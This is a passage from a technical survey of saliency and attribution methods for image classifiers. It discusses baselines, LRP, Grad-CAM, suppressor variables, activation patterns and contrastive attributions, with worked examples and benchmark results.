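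Attributions computed along any path from baseline to input satisfy completeness, so completeness alone does not determine the attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms. These axioms restrict how to divide a function's output among its inputs, but they do not determine whether the function should be a logit, a posterior or a difference between two logits.

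In the husky example, each logit is a linear function of the features, so its gradient is the same everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input. For the husky logit, Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline therefore gives the same values as gradient times input, and fur gets the largest. For the husky posterior, it gives 0 to fur, 0.44 to the muzzle and 0.45 to the eyes. The muzzle counts for far more here than in the posterior gradient at the input.

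This happens because the baseline, an input with no fur, no muzzle and no blue eyes, is not neutral. The classifier gives it a 0.85 probability of being a tabby. The line from the baseline to the input therefore runs from a cat to a husky, and the muzzle contributes most of its share near the start. With a baseline that had fur, a muzzle and brown eyes, the whole increase would go to the eyes. The choice of baseline can thus introduce a foil that the user did not specify.

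Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still describes the baseline as an uninformative input with a near-zero score. But a classifier that gives the target class a low score can still favor one rival over the others. In the example, the husky posterior at the zero baseline is only 0.06.

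The baseline also determines which missing features the map can show. For the brown-eyed animal, the eyes got zero in the contrast of malamute with husky under the zero baseline, but would get 3.49 under a baseline with blue eyes. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero, even if it is part of the dog's nose.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of the target class and redistributes it backwards, one layer at a time. In the notation of Samek and colleagues, x_j is the activation of unit j, w_jk is the weight from it to unit k in the next layer, and R_k is the relevance that unit k has already received. The basic rule is

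R_j = Σ_k [x_j w_jk / (Σ_i x_i w_ik + ε)] R_k

Each unit receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the units above it. The small number ε prevents division by zero. If ε is zero and the network has no additive constants, the total relevance is the same at every layer, so the relevances of the pixels add up to f(x).

Ancona and colleagues prove that this rule is equivalent to gradient times input, with the slope of each unit's activation function replaced by the ratio of the unit's output to its input. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the two methods give the same result. With activation functions whose output is not zero at an input of zero, such as the sigmoid, the ratio can become extremely large for inputs near zero. Ancona and colleagues found that the rule then failed to produce meaningful attributions.

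Signed relevance can reveal evidence for a rival class. Samek and colleagues used LRP to explain why a classifier labelled a text as medicine. "Sickness" and "body" were marked as evidence for medicine, and "astronaut" and "Shuttle" as evidence against it, since they point towards the topic of space. The map does not show which class is the rival, so a reader has to infer it from the words.

Another version, the alpha-beta rule, separates positive from negative contributions:

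R_j = Σ_k [α (x_j w_jk)⁺ / Σ_i (x_i w_ik)⁺ − β (x_j w_jk)⁻ / Σ_i (x_i w_ik)⁻] R_k

where ⁺ and ⁻ mark the positive and negative parts, and α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions remain, which gives the z⁺ rule.

In the husky example, the husky and malamute logits differ only in how much blue eyes lower them. The z⁺ rule discards both negative values, so for both logits it assigns 57% of the relevance to the fur, 43% to the muzzle and none to the eyes.

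### Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. Each feature map A^k records how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each position in the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each feature map by the average gradient of the class logit over its positions, of which there are Z:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂f_c/∂A^k_ij

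The heat map is then

L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU to remove regions that lower the class score, which they expected to belong to other categories. In networks that average the last feature maps and compute the logits directly from the averages, the weighted sum divides the logit among image positions, apart from a constant and a common scale. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* links the weighted sum to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In these networks, if the score is approximated by a linear function of the activations, the weighted sum at each position is that position's Shapley value, with the positions as players.

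Selvaraju and colleagues call a map "class-discriminative" if it localises the target category in the image. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, their maps marked the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". Such a map must depend on the class, but it need not mark the features that distinguish the class from its rivals. A "boxer" map that marked fur on the dog's back would be in the right place even if every rival class had fur too. The maps are also coarse, at 14 by 14 positions for one standard network, and they acknowledge that the "tiger cat" map leaves unclear why the network chose that class in particular.

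To add detail, they multiplied the Grad-CAM map by a map from guided backpropagation. This method changes how gradients pass backwards through each ReLU. If y is the input to the ReLU and R is the gradient arriving from above, the value passed on is

R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

The ordinary gradient requires only y > 0, while DeconvNet, an older method, requires only R > 0. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) points out that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet can both miss inputs that count against the class, because they set negative gradients to zero. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, has the same limitation.

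### Logit or probability

Descriptions of attribution methods often call the explained output f(x) or "the prediction", which could mean either the logit or the posterior. Papers that specify the output differ in which one they use.

| Method | Output explained |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | A function with values from 0 to 1; the example images come with softmax probabilities |
| Grad-CAM | The logit, though any differentiable output is possible |
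| Grad-CAM++ | The exponential of the logit, with formulas for the posterior as an alternative |
| LRP | "The prediction" in Samek and colleagues' account; other work uses the logit |

*Grad-CAM++* (2017), a variant meant to handle several objects of the same class, takes the gradient of the exponential of the class logit. This is the logit gradient multiplied by a single number that, unlike the posterior, does not depend on the other classes, so the exponential does not make the method contrastive.

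Software can further obscure whether a map is based on the logit or the posterior. Ancona and colleagues implement LRP in TensorFlow by redefining the slope of each activation function and then calling the ordinary gradient routine. That routine differentiates whichever output the user supplies, so it produces a logit map if the network ends before softmax and a posterior map if it ends after. The finished image does not record which output was used. Lerma and Lucas found Grad-CAM code that uses posteriors, although the original paper specifies logits. The difference is easy to overlook because both outputs give the same predicted label.

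The choice between logit and posterior affects one of the axioms of Integrated Gradients, implementation invariance, which requires two networks with identical outputs to receive identical attributions. Because softmax is shift-invariant, Lerma and Lucas conclude that only the posterior preserves this property. If the logits are treated as the network's output, the axiom still holds, but two classifiers that always make the same predictions can receive different maps.

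Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested whether attribution methods work better with class probabilities or logits. They retrained image classifiers to assign a particular class to any image containing a planted pattern. They then replaced each map's highest-ranked pixels with those from the clean image and checked whether the classifier still predicted that class. Grad-CAM and a related method worked better with probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients along a path worked better with logits. Results for plain gradients varied. The differences shrank as the number of classes increased.

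Lerma and Lucas recommended the opposite. But Yang and colleagues tested whether a map highlights a pattern that controls the class almost by itself. Their test does not show which output is better for two breeds that share most of their features.

### Why guided backpropagation recovers the image

Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain this with a small network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. Let y_j be a patch of the image, w_i a filter that the network applies to every patch, and V_ijk the weight from that filter's response at patch j to the logit of class k. The contribution of patch j to the guided backpropagation map is proportional to

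Σ_i max(V_ijk, 0) · w_i · 1[w_i · y_j > 0]

where the last factor is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 otherwise. The class enters only through V_ijk.

If all the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the filters that respond to a patch point in its direction on average, because their other components cancel. Each filter is multiplied by max(V_ijk, 0), whose average is positive and the same for every class. With enough filters, the weighted sum is therefore close to a multiple of the patch. Putting the patches together recovers the image, up to differences in strength between patches, whichever class is chosen.

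The ordinary gradient uses V_ijk as weights without setting negative values to zero. These weights average to zero, so the copies of the patch cancel and only noise remains. That noise depends on the class, even though it shows no recognisable picture. A recognisable picture is therefore not evidence that a map explains the decision.

The proof needs many filters relative to the size of a patch. For filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 keep the error small. A fully connected network would need far more, because each unit's patch is the whole image. In their tests, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units recovered the image less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters. DeconvNet also produces noise in the simplest network, but behaves much like guided backpropagation once the network includes max-pooling, which keeps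 only the largest response in each neighbourhood.

For trained networks, Nie and colleagues have an argument but no proof. Trained filters respond to particular patterns such as edges, so the map recovers only part of the image. They also argue that the modified gradients of different units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, are nearly the same. Any positively weighted average of them would then give the same map for every class. The only direct evidence for this similarity is the weights of two randomly chosen units, but giving the fully connected layers random weights hardly changed the map, which supports the conclusion. In another test, a tiny change to an image of a panda made the network label it a "busby", a type of fur hat. The ordinary gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map did not.

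The result also affects Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues valued for showing the stripes and pointed ears of the tiger cat. If this fine detail comes from a partial copy of the image, the coarse Grad-CAM map supplies nearly all the dependence on the class. The stripes would then appear because they are visible edges in the region of the cat, whether or not they affect the network's choice between "tiger cat" and another breed.

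### Rules that converge to one direction

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different mechanism in methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rule. The z⁺ rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. The relevance at the input is therefore

r_0 = Z₁⁺ Z₂⁺ ⋯ Z_n⁺ r_n

where r_n selects the target class. Sixt and colleagues prove that, as the number of layers increases, a product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form cγᵀ. Multiplying any vector v by it gives (γ · v)c. The target class can then change the overall size or sign of the map, but not the pattern c. Rescaling for display removes the difference in size.

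A network with two units per layer shows why. Suppose each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other one. After one layer, the split is 0.6 to 0.4 if all the relevance started in the first unit, and 0.4 to 0.6 if it started in the second. After five layers of mixing these positive amounts, both splits are within 0.0002 of one half, so they barely depend on where the relevance started.

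The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. It describes an infinite product, but Sixt and colleagues found exponentially fast convergence in simulations. Fully connected layers satisfy the conditions. Convolutions that process one position at a time do not mix positions, so convergence happens only within each position. The class can still affect which areas are bright, though not the detail inside them.

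To test trained networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with random vectors, passed them backwards through the network and compared the directions of the resulting vectors. They did this for 200 images on the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For almost all the modified rules, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, reached at least 0.99. Even in a six-layer network, the median for the z⁺ rule differed from 1 by less than a millionth.

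The basic LRP rule did not converge, as expected, since it is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, did not converge either. It did converge when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction. The theorem does not apply to the ordinary gradient, Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM, since these do not use the modified rules.

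Negative entries do not always prevent convergence, however. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 includes negative contributions but still converged in the tests. PatternAttribution, which weights each unit's inputs by an estimate of the signal in them, also converged, although Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must.

Proposed repairs only partly worked. One combines the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers with the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the class could then change the brightness of whole regions but not the detail within them. On ResNet-50, where the last convolutional layers already mix most of the image, the combination did not prevent global convergence. Contrastive LRP, which subtracts maps of different classes, increases the visible difference between classes but leaves the convergence unchanged.

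Both analyses concern ReLU networks, mostly convolutional ones, but the convergence theorem applies to any product of non-negative matrices that meets its conditions. Transformer networks use attention weights to control how information passes between words or image patches. These weights are never negative, so a method that only multiplies attention matrices across layers could converge in the same way. The theorem does not cover methods that also use the transformer's gradients or its other weights, because these can be negative.

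## Correlated features and the choice between weights and class associations

When features are correlated, a classifier's weight on a feature can differ from the feature's association with the class, even in a linear model with two classes. The choice of logit does not cause this difference, because such a model needs only one score, which already contrasts the two classes. The husky example excluded such correlations by assuming that features occur independently within each class.

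### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose a classifier has to tell a pale breed of dog from a dark one in photographs taken in varying light. Let s be 1 for the pale breed and −1 for the dark one, and let d be the brightness of the light relative to its average. The classifier receives the brightness of the coat, x₁, and of the wall behind the dog, x₂:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The breeds are equally common, and the light does not depend on the breed. The wall alone therefore gives no information about the breed, so its likelihood ratio is always 1. The coat is informative but unreliable. If d is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a classifier that uses only the coat is right 84% of the time. Subtracting the wall from the coat gives x₁ − x₂ = s, which always identifies the breed. This exact solution has weights w = (1, −1), so the wall's weight is as large in magnitude as the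 coat's.

The wall is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the class but that a model uses to cancel noise in another feature. It can still determine the classification, since a coat brightness of 1 means a pale dog if the wall is at 0 but a dark dog if the wall is at 2. In the husky example, a feature's own likelihood ratio determined its effect on the odds. Here the wall's effect depends on the coat, because identifying the breed requires both.

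The weights can also change even if the classes stay the same. If the light affected the wall twice as strongly, so that x₂ = 2d, the exact weights would be (1, −1/2), although the breeds would differ just as before. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses the same two-feature example to argue that the noise, which it calls the distractor, largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights.

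Suppressors also occur outside images. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need to adjust the reading for the patient's age. A doctor who sees a large weight on age could wrongly conclude that the disease is more common at some ages.

### Activation patterns

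Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction in 2014 for linear models of brain-imaging data. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, explain it as a change of direction. The weights belong to a backward model, which recovers the signal from the features. The corresponding forward model describes how the signal appears in each feature. For a model with one output, the coefficients of the forward model are

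a = Cov(x) w / Var(w · x)

where Cov(x) is the matrix of variances and covariances of the features. This list of coefficients is the activation pattern. The product Cov(x) w contains the covariance of each feature with the model's output, and the division only changes the scale.

In the example, let σ² be the variance of the light. The coat then has variance 1 + σ², the wall has variance σ², and their covariance is also σ². The two entries of Cov(x) w are

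- coat: (1 + σ²) × 1 + σ² × (−1) = 1
- wall: σ² × 1 + σ² × (−1) = 0

The pattern is zero on the wall no matter how much the light varies. The weights describe how the classifier combines the two features, and the pattern describes how each feature varies with the output.

An activation pattern also measures contrast between the classes rather than typicality, but it does so for each feature on its own. When the output equals s, as here, the covariance of a feature with the output is half the difference between the feature's averages in the two classes. A feature that both breeds always have, such as fur, would therefore get zero even though it is typical of both.

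Computing the pattern requires the data as well as the model, because the same weights can give different patterns on different data. If the coat and the wall varied independently, a model with the same weights would have a non-zero pattern on both, and a bright wall would be evidence for the dark breed.

### Which methods credit suppressor variables

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived what common explanation methods give for a noisier version of this problem. Both features have normally distributed noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, but only the first depends on the class. The best classifier is linear, and its weights satisfy

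w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

The suppressor gets a non-zero weight whenever the noise is correlated. With a correlation of −0.8 and variances of 1 and 0.15, its weight is more than twice that of the informative feature, so keeping only the top-ranked features would not remove it.

The table shows the results of several of these methods in the noise-free example, for a dark dog in bright light with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The classifier's output is −1.

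| Method | Coat | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input; basic LRP; Integrated Gradients from zero | 1 | −2 |
| Shapley values, marginal | 1 | −2 |
| Shapley values, conditional | −0.12 | −0.88 |
| Smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. Calculating it requires a rule for the model's output when only some features are known. The marginal version fills in the missing features from their overall distribution, ignoring their correlations with the known ones. The conditional version uses the expected output given the known features.

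Taking correlations into account does not remove the suppressor here. Given the coat alone, the expected output is 0.76, which indicates a pale dog. Adding the wall, which shows that the light was bright, lowers the output to −1, so the wall gets most of the credit for the correct answer. Wilming and colleagues found that both versions also credit the suppressor in their noisier problem. They found the same for counterfactual explanations and for LIME, which fits a linear model around one input.

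The same applies to some tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Setting the wall to zero in the example changes the output from −1 to 1, so a deletion test would count the wall as important. Wilming and colleagues prove that, in their noisier problem, deleting the suppressor or shuffling its values increases the classifier's error whenever the noise is correlated. A map can therefore score worse on such tests for leaving out a feature that has no association with the class.

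Four of the methods Wilming and colleagues analysed give the suppressor a score of exactly zero. These are the activation pattern, two methods based on the expected output given a single feature, and a variant of Shapley values based on each feature's correlation with the class. Wilming and colleagues attribute this result to the methods' use of the training data's statistics, but conditional Shapley values use those statistics too and still give the suppressor a nonzero score. The four successful methods also relate each feature individually to the output or the class. This is why they ignore suppressors, but it can also make them miss features that are informative only in combination.

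### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues extended activation patterns to deep networks by treating each unit as a small linear model that computes y = w · x from the activations x in the layer below. They divide x into a signal, which carries y, and a distractor, which the weights cancel. Among existing methods, gradient times input implicitly treats the whole input as signal, while DeconvNet and guided backpropagation implicitly treat the signal as pointing in the direction of the weights.

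Their simplest alternative estimates the signal's direction from training data as Cov(x, y) / Var(y), which is the activation pattern of the unit. For units followed by a ReLU, they compute a separate pattern from the inputs that make y positive, because the ReLU blocks the others:

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y]) / (w · E₊[xy] − w · E₊[x] E[y])

Here E averages over all inputs and E₊ only over those with positive y. PatternNet runs the usual backward pass with a₊ in place of each unit's weights. PatternAttribution instead uses each weight multiplied by the corresponding entry of a₊. For the coat and the wall, both methods give (1, 0).

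That result depends on the network having a single layer. Suppose a first layer copies the two features before a second layer subtracts them. The second layer's pattern still selects only the copy of the coat. But the coat unit's pattern includes the wall, because the coat and the wall both vary with the light. With σ = 1, PatternNet now gives (1, 0.5), even though the network computes the same function. PatternAttribution still gives (1, 0), because the coat unit has no weight on the wall.

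Kindermans and colleagues tested the signal estimates on VGG-16 by measuring how well a linear model could reconstruct each unit's output from the part of the input that an estimate discarded. A good estimate leaves little to reconstruct. In the higher layers, the weight directions did barely better than random directions, while the learned patterns did much better. This suggests that real networks also use many of their weights to cancel noise.

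They also divided images into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced up to 100 of them with their average colour, starting with the highest-ranked. The network's confidence fell fastest with the rankings from PatternAttribution. The simpler linear pattern did worse than treating the whole image as signal. A map can also score well on a deletion test by crediting suppressors, so the result does not establish that PatternAttribution's maps exclude them. According to Sixt and colleagues, PatternAttribution is also one of the methods whose maps barely change with the target class.

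### Benchmarks with known answers

With constructed data, researchers know which features differ between the classes and can check saliency maps against them. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a noise pattern unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. A classifier could therefore use the upper right to help remove noise from the upper left, although the upper right had no association with the class. Every pixel also had correlated random noise.

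They trained linear classifiers at five signal strengths, from no signal to one that allowed nearly perfect accuracy, and measured how well each map separated class-related pixels from the rest. Their main score is the probability that a class-related pixel ranks above an unrelated one, so random maps score 0.5. At the highest signal strength, activation patterns, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to a perfect score of 1. LIME and methods that shuffle feature values levelled off at around 0.6, while LRP and Shapley values were in between. LRP and the shuffling methods gave the noise-only corner more importance than the signal-only corner.

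The benchmark defines highlighting a suppressor as an error, which favours activation patterns. Its results show how much the methods differ under that definition, but they don't test the definition itself. Wilming and colleagues also noticed that the maps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution for a single image closely matched the methods' average maps and barely resembled the image. A map can thus score well by showing where the classes differ in general, without explaining much about the particular image.

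Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved to problems that mostly require nonlinear models. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels, with 40,000 in each data set, and contain T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four blocks. They tested sixteen methods on linear models, fully connected networks and convolutional networks, using four tasks:

- In the linear task, a T appears near one corner or an L near the opposite one.
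- In the multiplicative task, the same shapes scale the background instead of adding to it.
- In the rigid task, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign (both brighter or both darker than the background) or opposite signs.

The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so pixels beside a shape can act as suppressors for the noise within it. In most cases, the maps were worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. With smoothed noise, a simple edge filter that ignores the classifier outperformed nearly all the explanation methods in the rigid and XOR tasks. Clark and colleagues caution that the shapes in the rigid task were unusually conspicuous.

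No method was best on every task. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task but less well on most of the nonlinear ones, particularly when the shape could move. They were the best methods on XOR. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the methods' tendency to draw both shapes, since both are always present in that task. Map quality also varied widely with the type of network in the rigid task with smoothed noise, even though the fully connected and convolutional networks reached 99.5% and 100% accuracy.

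The XOR task also shows a limit of defining importance by each feature's association with the class. Each shape is positive as often as negative in both classes, so no single pixel reveals the class. A strict test of one feature at a time would therefore reject every pixel, including those of the shapes. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features that determine the class by construction, but users of real data usually don't know which features those are. Wilming and colleagues had already acknowledged that the information about the class may lie only in dependencies between features.

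### PatternLocal

PatternLocal, the method Gjølbye and colleagues introduced in 2025, computes an activation pattern separately for the neighbourhood of each input. It works in four steps:

1. Represent the image by a set of features h(x), such as pixels or groups of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Fit a linear model with weights w to the classifier's behaviour around the image, using LIME or a similar method.
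3. Compute the linear model's output, ỹ = w · h(x), for the training images, and give more influence to those closest to the image.
4. Compute how each feature varies with ỹ among these weighted images:

a = Cov(h(x), ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

The number λ keeps the result stable when there are few nearby images. The method uses the linear model's output because using the true labels would explain the task instead of the classifier.

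Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the class is the sign of s₁s₂. The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) recovers s₁s₂ exactly. Its gradient w is generally non-zero on the suppressor x₃, but its components always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The covariance of x₃ with the output of the linear model with weights w is σ²(w₁ − w₂ + w₃), where σ² is the variance of d. This covariance is therefore zero, so PatternLocal assigns zero to x₃.

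However, this calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set, and concentrating on nearby images changes them. In the example of the coat and the wall, suppose s is also normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the influence of a training image falls off with distance as a bell curve of width h. The ratio of the wall's importance to the coat's is then −1/(1 + h²), which is −0.1 for a width of 3 and −0.5 for a width of 1. In a very narrow neighbourhood it approaches −1, the ratio of the original weights. PatternLocal therefore involves a compromise between describing the classifier locally and removing suppressors.

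In the XAI-TRIS tests, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods on XOR and on the rigid task with independent noise. On the rigid task with smoothed noise, it beat the other explanation methods but was no better than edge filters, and sometimes worse. When Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with correlated noise in the XOR task, PatternLocal's performance remained stable while the other methods' performance declined.

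The methods' settings were tuned on validation images by comparing the maps with the correct answers. This probably favoured PatternLocal, which had four settings to tune, while plain gradients and guided backpropagation had none. In practice, those answers are not available.

In a second test, a convolutional network had to classify artificial lesions in brain scans as regular or irregular in shape. The table gives two error measures, both better when lower. The distance is how far the map's importance would have to move to match the lesions. The share outside is the proportion of importance that falls outside the lesions.

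| Method | Distance, full map | Share outside, full map | Distance, top scores only | Share outside, top scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Edge filter (Laplace) | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

On the full maps, PatternLocal did worse than Integrated Gradients and even the edge filter. It had the smallest distance only when Gjølbye and colleagues kept just the scores above 0.9, on a scale up to 1. They argue that users often look only at the most important regions. Even with this threshold, PatternLocal placed more importance outside the lesions than Integrated Gradients, whose results varied greatly between scans.

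PatternLocal also needs representative training images that are similar to the one it explains and have corresponding features in the same places. This requirement is realistic for standardised medical scans. Gjølbye and colleagues expect more difficulty with ordinary photographs, where the same object can appear anywhere.

### Explaining the model or the data

Haufe and colleagues argue that people usually take "important" to mean that a feature is related to what the model predicts. They therefore propose that a method may give a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the target, a requirement they call the statistical association property. They consider it necessary for checking a model against expert knowledge, discovering scientific relationships and choosing what to change in the real world. For example, a researcher looking for causes of a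 disease would waste effort on a suppressor.

They also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In the example, turning up the light brightens the coat and the wall equally, but the weight on the wall keeps the classifier's output the same. Similarly, a hiring model's non-zero weight on sex might remove a difference between men and women from another feature, so the weight alone does not establish that the model discriminates.

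But repainting the wall changes x₂ without changing the coat, and can reverse the classification. An engineer who wants to know when the classifier will fail needs to know about the wall, and an activation pattern would not show it. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to identify every feature a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones. They conclude that no single explanation can serve all purposes.

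A related debate is whether Shapley value explanations should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application. For a linear model with weights β, the marginal version gives each feature βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's average. A feature that the model doesn't use always gets zero, but the marginal version can evaluate the model on impossible combinations of features. The conditional version avoids these combinations but can credit features that aren't inputs to the model. For example, Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model of five-year mortality fitted to data from 25,535 people, but the conditional version still gave it importance because it was correlated with features such as waist circumference.

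They tested both versions on two applications. For a model that predicts loan defaults, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, which makes it more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because it also credited genes that the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones. This makes it more useful to a biologist looking for genes to investigate, who cares less about which of them a particular model used.

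Being "true to the data" is different from having the association property. Conditional Shapley values can assign credit to body mass index when the model ignores it, but they also assigned most of the credit to the wall in the two-breed example. They measure how much learning a feature's value changes the expected output when other features may already be known. An activation pattern measures only how each feature, taken alone, varies with the output.

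*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, which depends on how the features influence each other. The paper shows that, for a linear model with two features, this version matches the marginal one if a common cause explains the features' correlation. The light is such a cause for the coat and the wall, so the causal version would also credit the wall. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the marginal and conditional versions as controversial.

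In a saliency map, weights and gradients show how the classifier's output would change if one input changed and the others stayed fixed. Suppressors belong in such a map because they can be deciding features. Activation patterns show which features individually differ between the classes. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that both kinds of method select. In the example, that would keep the coat but hide the classifier's dependence on the wall. Showing the weights (1, −1) beside the pattern (1, 0) would make clear that the classifier uses the wall even though the wall is not evidence for either breed.

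## Attribution methods that compare a class with its rivals

Separate explanations of two similar classes can look almost the same even when the classifier can distinguish the classes. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, found this when they explained Alaskan malamutes and Siberian huskies with six groups of image patches per breed, one for each main feature behind the prediction. When they joined the malamute patches into one image, the classifier gave malamute a probability of 0.14 and ranked "Eskimo dog" higher. Patches selected to separate malamutes from huskies raised the malamute probability to 0.50.

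Contrastive attribution changes the quantity to be explained. Most versions start from a weighted sum of logits,

F(x) = Σ_k β_k f_k(x)

with a positive coefficient β for the target class and negative ones for the foils. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit adds (Σ_k β_k) g(x) to F. The gradient of F is therefore shift-invariant if the coefficients sum to zero. An ordinary logit map fails this test because its only coefficient is 1. Methods with their own backward rules can fail even when the coefficients do sum to zero.

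### Mean, max and weighted contrasts

In 2022, Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compared three choices of coefficients. For a target t among K classes, the contrasts are

- mean: ∇f_t − [1/(K − 1)] Σ_{s≠t} ∇f_s
- max: ∇f_t − ∇f_r, where r is the rival with the highest logit
- weighted: ∇f_t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s ∇f_s, where α_s = exp(f_s) / Σ_{k≠t} exp(f_k)

In all three, the coefficients sum to zero. For the invented husky with fur, a muzzle and blue eyes, they give:

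| Contrast | Fur | Dog muzzle | Blue eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 3.04 | 3.01 |
| Max | 0 | 0 | 3.49 |
| Weighted | 0 | 0.32 | 3.44 |

The mean contrast gives the two rivals, malamute and tabby, equal weight. The max contrast uses only the malamute, so the muzzle disappears. The weighted contrast gives the malamute 95% of the weight and the tabby 5%, in proportion to their probabilities.

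The weight α_s equals p(s | x) / (1 − p(t | x)), the rival's share of the probability that the target leaves over. Dividing the earlier formula for ∇ log p(t | x) by 1 − p(t | x) therefore gives

∇f_t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s ∇f_s = ∇p(t | x) / [p(t | x)(1 − p(t | x))]

The weighted contrast is proportional to the gradient of the posterior, so their maps look the same when rescaled for display. It equals the gradient of log [p(t | x) / (1 − p(t | x))], the log odds of the target against all its rivals combined. Unlike the posterior gradient, it doesn't have to shrink as the classifier becomes more confident.

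Wang and Wang extended the equivalence to Grad-CAM, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. It holds for the first two, which use the gradient at a single input. But Integrated Gradients averages gradients over many inputs, and the factor p(t | x)(1 − p(t | x)) varies from one input to the next.

Wang and Wang found that, with 200 bird species, maps from the mean contrast looked almost the same as those from ordinary Grad-CAM. They explained that the positive and negative contributions of so many rivals cancel in the average. The zero-sum result for logits suggests another reason. The mean contrast equals K/(K − 1) times the difference between the target's logit and the average logit. If training has brought the average close to zero, subtracting it changes almost nothing.

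### Contrast with modified backward rules

Earlier methods put the contrast into the backward pass. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, sent a total relevance of 1 down from the target class and divided it at each layer as the z⁺ rule of LRP does, using only positive contributions. For the contrast, they added an imaginary opposite for each class, such as "non-elephant", with the signs of all its weights reversed. The map is the positive part of

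C − C̄ = P₀ (P₁ − P̄₁) P₂ ⋯ P_{n−1}

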